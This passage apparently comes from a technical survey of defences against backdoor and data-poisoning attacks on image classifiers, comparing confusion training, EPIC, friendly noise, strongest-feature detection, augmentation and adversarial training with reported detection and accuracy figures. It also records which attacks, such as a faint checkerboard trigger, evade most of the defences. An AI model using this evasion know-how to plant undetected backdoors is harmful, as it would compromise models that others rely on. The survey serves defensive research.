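If a network recognises poisoned bird images by their trigger and other bird images by wings and beaks, the poisoned images may form a separate group in feature space. Spectral Signatures finds the direction in which a class's features vary most and removes the images that lie furthest along it. Activation Clustering splits each class's features into two groups and removes the smaller one if the groups appear distinct.

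A small group of poisoned images is hard to find this way. If a share η of a class lies at a distance D from the rest, it adds η(1 − η)D² to the variance in that direction. To double the natural variance in a class of 5,000, a group of 500 poisoned images must lie about 3.3 standard deviations from the other images, and a group of 20 must lie about 16 standard deviations away.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, argue that defenders, who control the training, should train a network solely to expose the poison rather than wait for such a separation to appear.

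### Training on scrambled labels

Qi and colleagues call their method confusion training. It requires a small set of images without triggers, between 250 and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. The defender first trains a network normally on the suspect data. Training then continues on two batches at a time, one from the suspect data with its given labels and one from the clean set with random wrong labels. The loss is

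[L(suspect batch) + (λ − 1) · L(scrambled batch)] / λ,

where a large λ gives the scrambled batch most of the weight. The wrong labels change at every step, so the network can't memorise them.

The scrambled batch teaches the network that wings and beaks do not predict "bird", but it contains no triggers, so the link between the trigger and "bird" survives. At the end, the network misclassifies most clean images but still classifies poisoned images as labelled, so the defender flags the images whose predictions match their labels. Repeating the process makes the difference clearer, because after each round the defender removes from the suspect batch the images with the highest loss, which are mostly clean.

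The first two rows of the next table give Qi and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, and the last row gives results from Yang and colleagues' tests of their checkerboard. Each entry is the detection rate, with the false-positive rate in brackets.

| Attack | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | 58.7% (4.3%) | 0% (5.6%) | 100% (0.7%) |
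| SIG | 99.0% (28.6%) | 99.5% (2.6%) | 100% (0.3%) |
| Checkerboard, 20 images | 0% (15%) | – | 0% (1.6%) |

Confusion training was nearly perfect on the two older attacks but found none of the checkerboard poison. It looks for the target class before it looks for individual poisoned images, and here it did not find the right class. Yang and colleagues suggest that because the trigger is so faint, the scrambled labels make the network lose the trigger association along with the natural ones. The small number of poisoned images may also have contributed.

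The need for clean images is another weakness, because a defender cannot easily confirm that images are clean. Han and colleagues cite a study of five other defences that rely on trusted images. All five failed when less than 1% of those images were poisoned, and one performed worse than random selection with a single poisoned image among 100.

### Isolated gradients and sharp losses

Attacks such as *Witches' Brew* and *Sleeper Agent* give each poisoned image its own perturbation, so the images don't need to share a visible pattern. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found that when the victim trained from scratch, only about 8% of the 500 images poisoned by *Witches' Brew* were responsible for the attack's success. The perturbation budget was too small to give the others a gradient close enough to the attacker's goal.

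At different stages of training, the effective *Witches' Brew* poison images lay inside either class or between the two. They did not have the highest loss or the lowest confidence, and filters based on those measures removed many clean images while missing the effective poison. This is evidence against treating nearness to a boundary as a general sign of strong poison, although *Witches' Brew* is not a backdoor attack.

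During training, the gradients of the effective poison images moved away from those of their class, each along a different path, so they resembled neither the rest of the class nor one another. The researchers' defence, EPIC, uses gradients to pick a set of representative images from each class, assigns every other image to the nearest representative, and drops the representatives with no other images assigned to them. It repeats this every few passes through the data. In one set of tests, EPIC reduced the success rate of *Witches' Brew* from 45% to 1% and that of *Sleeper Agent* from 78.5% to 11.6%, while clean accuracy fell by about five and six percentage points, respectively.

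EPIC's main limitation is that it depends on this isolation. The researchers acknowledge that poisoned images with similar gradients could survive the filter. Images that share a fixed trigger may have similar gradients, so EPIC's results on *Sleeper Agent* may not carry over to the checkerboard trigger.

Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, keep all the images and disrupt the perturbations instead. They observed that an effective poisoned image sits on a narrow peak of high loss, and that the network learns the perturbation as training flattens this peak. A poisoned image has to match a particular gradient closely, so moving it slightly off the peak spoils the match.

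After five passes through the data, the defence finds a "friendly" noise pattern ε for each image x by minimising

KL( f(x + ε), f(x) ) − λ‖ε‖₂,

with no pixel value changing by more than 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. KL measures how much the predicted probabilities change, so the result is the largest noise that barely affects the network's answer. The defence also adds fresh random noise at every step. Together, the two kinds of noise reduced the success of *Witches' Brew* from 75% to zero, while clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 91.5%. Stronger random noise alone worked about as well but usually cost more accuracy.

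Liu and colleagues also compared defences against *Sleeper Agent*, averaging over 24 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 91.6% |
| Neural Cleanse | 85.1% | 92.3% |
| Strong data augmentation | 69.8% | 91.3% |
| ABL | 67.2% | 81.3% |
| Spectral Signatures | 37.2% | 89.9% |
| EPIC, mild setting | 23.9% | 89.6% |
| Friendly noise and random noise | 21.5% | 89.8% |
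| Activation Clustering | 15.2% | 72.4% |
| Training with limited, noisy gradients | 13.1% | 70.0% |
| EPIC, stronger setting | 9.1% | 86.2% |

No defence kept attack success below 20% while keeping clean accuracy within five points of the undefended model. Friendly noise was much less effective when the victim retrained only the last layer of an existing network. Against *Poison Frogs!*, it reduced attack success from 100% to 30%, but accuracy fell from 92% to 79%. EPIC did better in that setting, reducing the success rate of a weaker version of the attack from 40% to zero with no loss of accuracy.

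### A trigger as an ordinary feature

All these defences assume that poison differs from clean data in some particular way. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that defenders must make some such assumption. They pasted computer-generated hats on cat photographs from ImageNet and kept the label "cat". The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" whenever they put a hat on something else. Real cats sometimes wear hats, so a defender cannot tell from the data alone whether an attacker added the hats.

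Some triggers arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers to another animal makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer". A detector that flagged every such feature would flag much of what a model legitimately learns.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be a model's average margin on images with a certain feature when k other images with that feature are in the training set. The feature's strength is

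s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

or how much one more example helps. Photographs of a rare dog breed form a strong feature, because each one noticeably improves the model's recognition of that breed. Grass is a weak feature. The assumption is tied to what the attacker wants. Without poison the model should ignore the trigger, and with all the poison it should respond strongly, so the strength must be large somewhere in between.

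To measure strength, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 and estimated how each training image affected every other image's margin. They then searched for groups of images that strengthen one another and usually removed the 10% of images that appeared most often in these groups. The table shows the retrained model's accuracy on triggered images, so higher numbers are better for the defender. All four attacks are versions of the label-consistent attack.

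| Carriers | No defence | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially perturbed, less poison | 75.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 83.7% |
| Adversarially perturbed, more poison | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 84.8% |
| Not adversarially perturbed, less poison | 71.7% | 73.3% | 82.7% | 84.0% |
| Not adversarially perturbed, more poison | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 84.7% |

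The method worked in all four cases and reduced clean accuracy by two to three points. The researchers also checked the assumption directly, using the true list of poisoned images to measure the trigger's strength. Hard carriers did not weaken the assumption, since a randomly chosen poisoned image ranked above a randomly chosen clean one 99.9% of the time with perturbed carriers and at least 97% of the time without them.

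The assumption failed in one of the four dirty-label tests, which used a lot of poison. Half of the poison was enough for the network to learn the trigger fully, so one more image added nothing and the measured strength was almost zero. Training the networks on smaller random subsets fixed the problem. Very efficient triggers, which Khaddaj and colleagues did not test, might cause the same problem. With the checkerboard, for example, a single poisoned image achieves most of the success of 20, so the later ones add little.

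A faint trigger's measured strength may be low because the network responds only slightly to it at the level used in training. But the experiments on trigger strength showed that the same network may respond almost every time to a stronger version.

### Data augmentation and adversarial training

Some defenders change the training so that the network learns the trigger less well, without trying to find the poison. In mixup, each training image is a weighted average of two images, and its label is the same weighted average of their labels. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the area each image covers.

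*Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) justifies mixup with reasoning similar to the two-point argument. If images with other labels surround a poisoned image, the network has to assign the poisoned image's label to a small region around it. Mixup trains the network to change its prediction gradually between images, which should remove such regions.

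The tests only partly support this idea. When 10% of the target class carried a patch, the attack succeeded 42% of the time with mixup and 23% with CutMix. When the whole class carried it, those rates rose to 100% and 36%. *DP-InstaHide* (2021) also found that mixup failed when the whole class carried the patch, while CutMix reduced the attack's success from 98.3% to 14.1%. Mixup averages two images, which makes the patch fainter but leaves it linked to the target label, whereas CutMix often cuts the patch up. CutMix barely changed clean accuracy in either study.

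Adversarial training limits steepness more directly, because it trains the network to give an image the same label after any change that stays within a budget. If the stamp is within that budget, the network should be unable to fit both a frog labelled "frog" and the same frog stamped and labelled "bird".

The results in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) match this prediction. Adversarial training reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to at most 5%. With 5% of the data poisoned, the adversarially trained model had a training error of 7%, compared with 1% for an ordinary model, but its test error was only 3%. It had apparently failed to fit much of the poison.

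This protection depends on the kind of change the network learns to withstand. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, found that training against spatial distortions gave notable protection from patch triggers, and that training against a mixture of changes protected against more attacks. In Liu and colleagues' tests, standard adversarial training lowered the success rate of *Witches' Brew* only from 75% to 60%.

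*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) lists five studies of the trade-off between adversarial and backdoor robustness and reports their general finding that models trained to withstand certain adversarial attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors. One possible reason is that adversarial training makes a network ignore faint natural features, because small changes can disrupt them. A bold patch exceeds the perturbation limit used in training, so it remains reliable, and the network may depend on it more.

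*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched unpoisoned ImageNet models for "natural backdoors", patterns that act as triggers even though nobody planted them. In models with mild adversarial training, one search method still found small patterns that worked more than 70% of the time. With the strongest adversarial training, it found only patterns too large to count as backdoors. The study concludes that adversarial training helps somewhat but considerably reduces accuracy.

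### Tests on recent attacks

The largest recent test of defences against a clean-label attack is by Yang and colleagues, who tried 19 against the checkerboard, mostly on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned images. They designed the attack, so they had an interest in seeing the defences fail, but the failures were large and covered every family of defence:

- **Training changes and model repair.** Five methods, including ABL, left the attack success rate between 94.8% and 97.6%. ABL also lowered clean accuracy from 94.2% to 91.4%.
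- **Flagging training images.** PoisonSpot, designed for clean-label attacks, found 5% of the poison, or one image in 20, and wrongly flagged 74% of the clean images. ASSET found 25% of the poison and flagged 39% of the clean images.
- **Checking the finished model.** Neural Cleanse and several newer detectors did not recognise the model as backdoored. Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch, but the checkerboard covers the whole image.
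- **Checking inputs in use.** The better of two detectors caught 49% of triggered images and also flagged 14% of clean ones.

Blurring the images worked much better. It reduced the attack success rate to below 1% on CIFAR-10 and about 10% on larger photographs, but lowered accuracy by one to three percentage points. However, a modified attack with more poison still succeeded more than half the time against the same blur. Even a defender who knew the exact pattern and subtracted it from every input only halved the attack's success rate.

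Han and colleagues had more success by giving the defender more information. In SAGE, experts examine a small number of training images closely and confirm some as clean and others as poisoned. A network trained on different photographs then compares every remaining image with these. The estimated probability that image i is poisoned is

Σ exp(τ · sim(i, j)) · gⱼ / Σ exp(τ · sim(i, j)),

where the sums run over the examined images, sim is the cosine similarity of their features, and gⱼ is 1 for poison and 0 for clean images. Suppose τ is 10, and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to one confirmed poison and 0.5 to three clean images. Its estimated probability of being poisoned is 95%. Nothing has to be fitted to the examined images, so a few dozen can be enough.

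On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of three targeted clean-label attacks and discarded less than 2% of the training data. Han and colleagues also tested it against Narcissus and three versions of the hard-image attacks from *Wicked Oddities*, and report that it was the only defence to suppress these backdoors without discarding too much data. Only one other defence reduced attack success much further, and it discarded so many images that the model's accuracy fell below 50%. But SAGE can start only after someone has confirmed a few poisoned images, and the annotators did very badly at that step.

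### What else a filter removes

Defences that discard unusual images also discard rare but genuine ones. Alex and colleagues warn that BaDLoss may flag images from small classes more often, because a network's loss on them is less stable, and so may make the model worse on classes where it is already weak. Khaddaj and colleagues' method has a related problem, because a rare dog breed that appears in a few photographs can be a strong feature for the same reason a trigger is. They point out that many features a model needs to classify new images appear in only a few training examples.

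Hard images are also often the most useful for training. Paul and colleagues kept only the hardest half of CIFAR-10 and lost no accuracy. A defender who discards the hardest 10% of the 5,000 bird photographs to remove 20 poisoned ones will also lose at least 480 genuine ones, probably including many of the ostriches.
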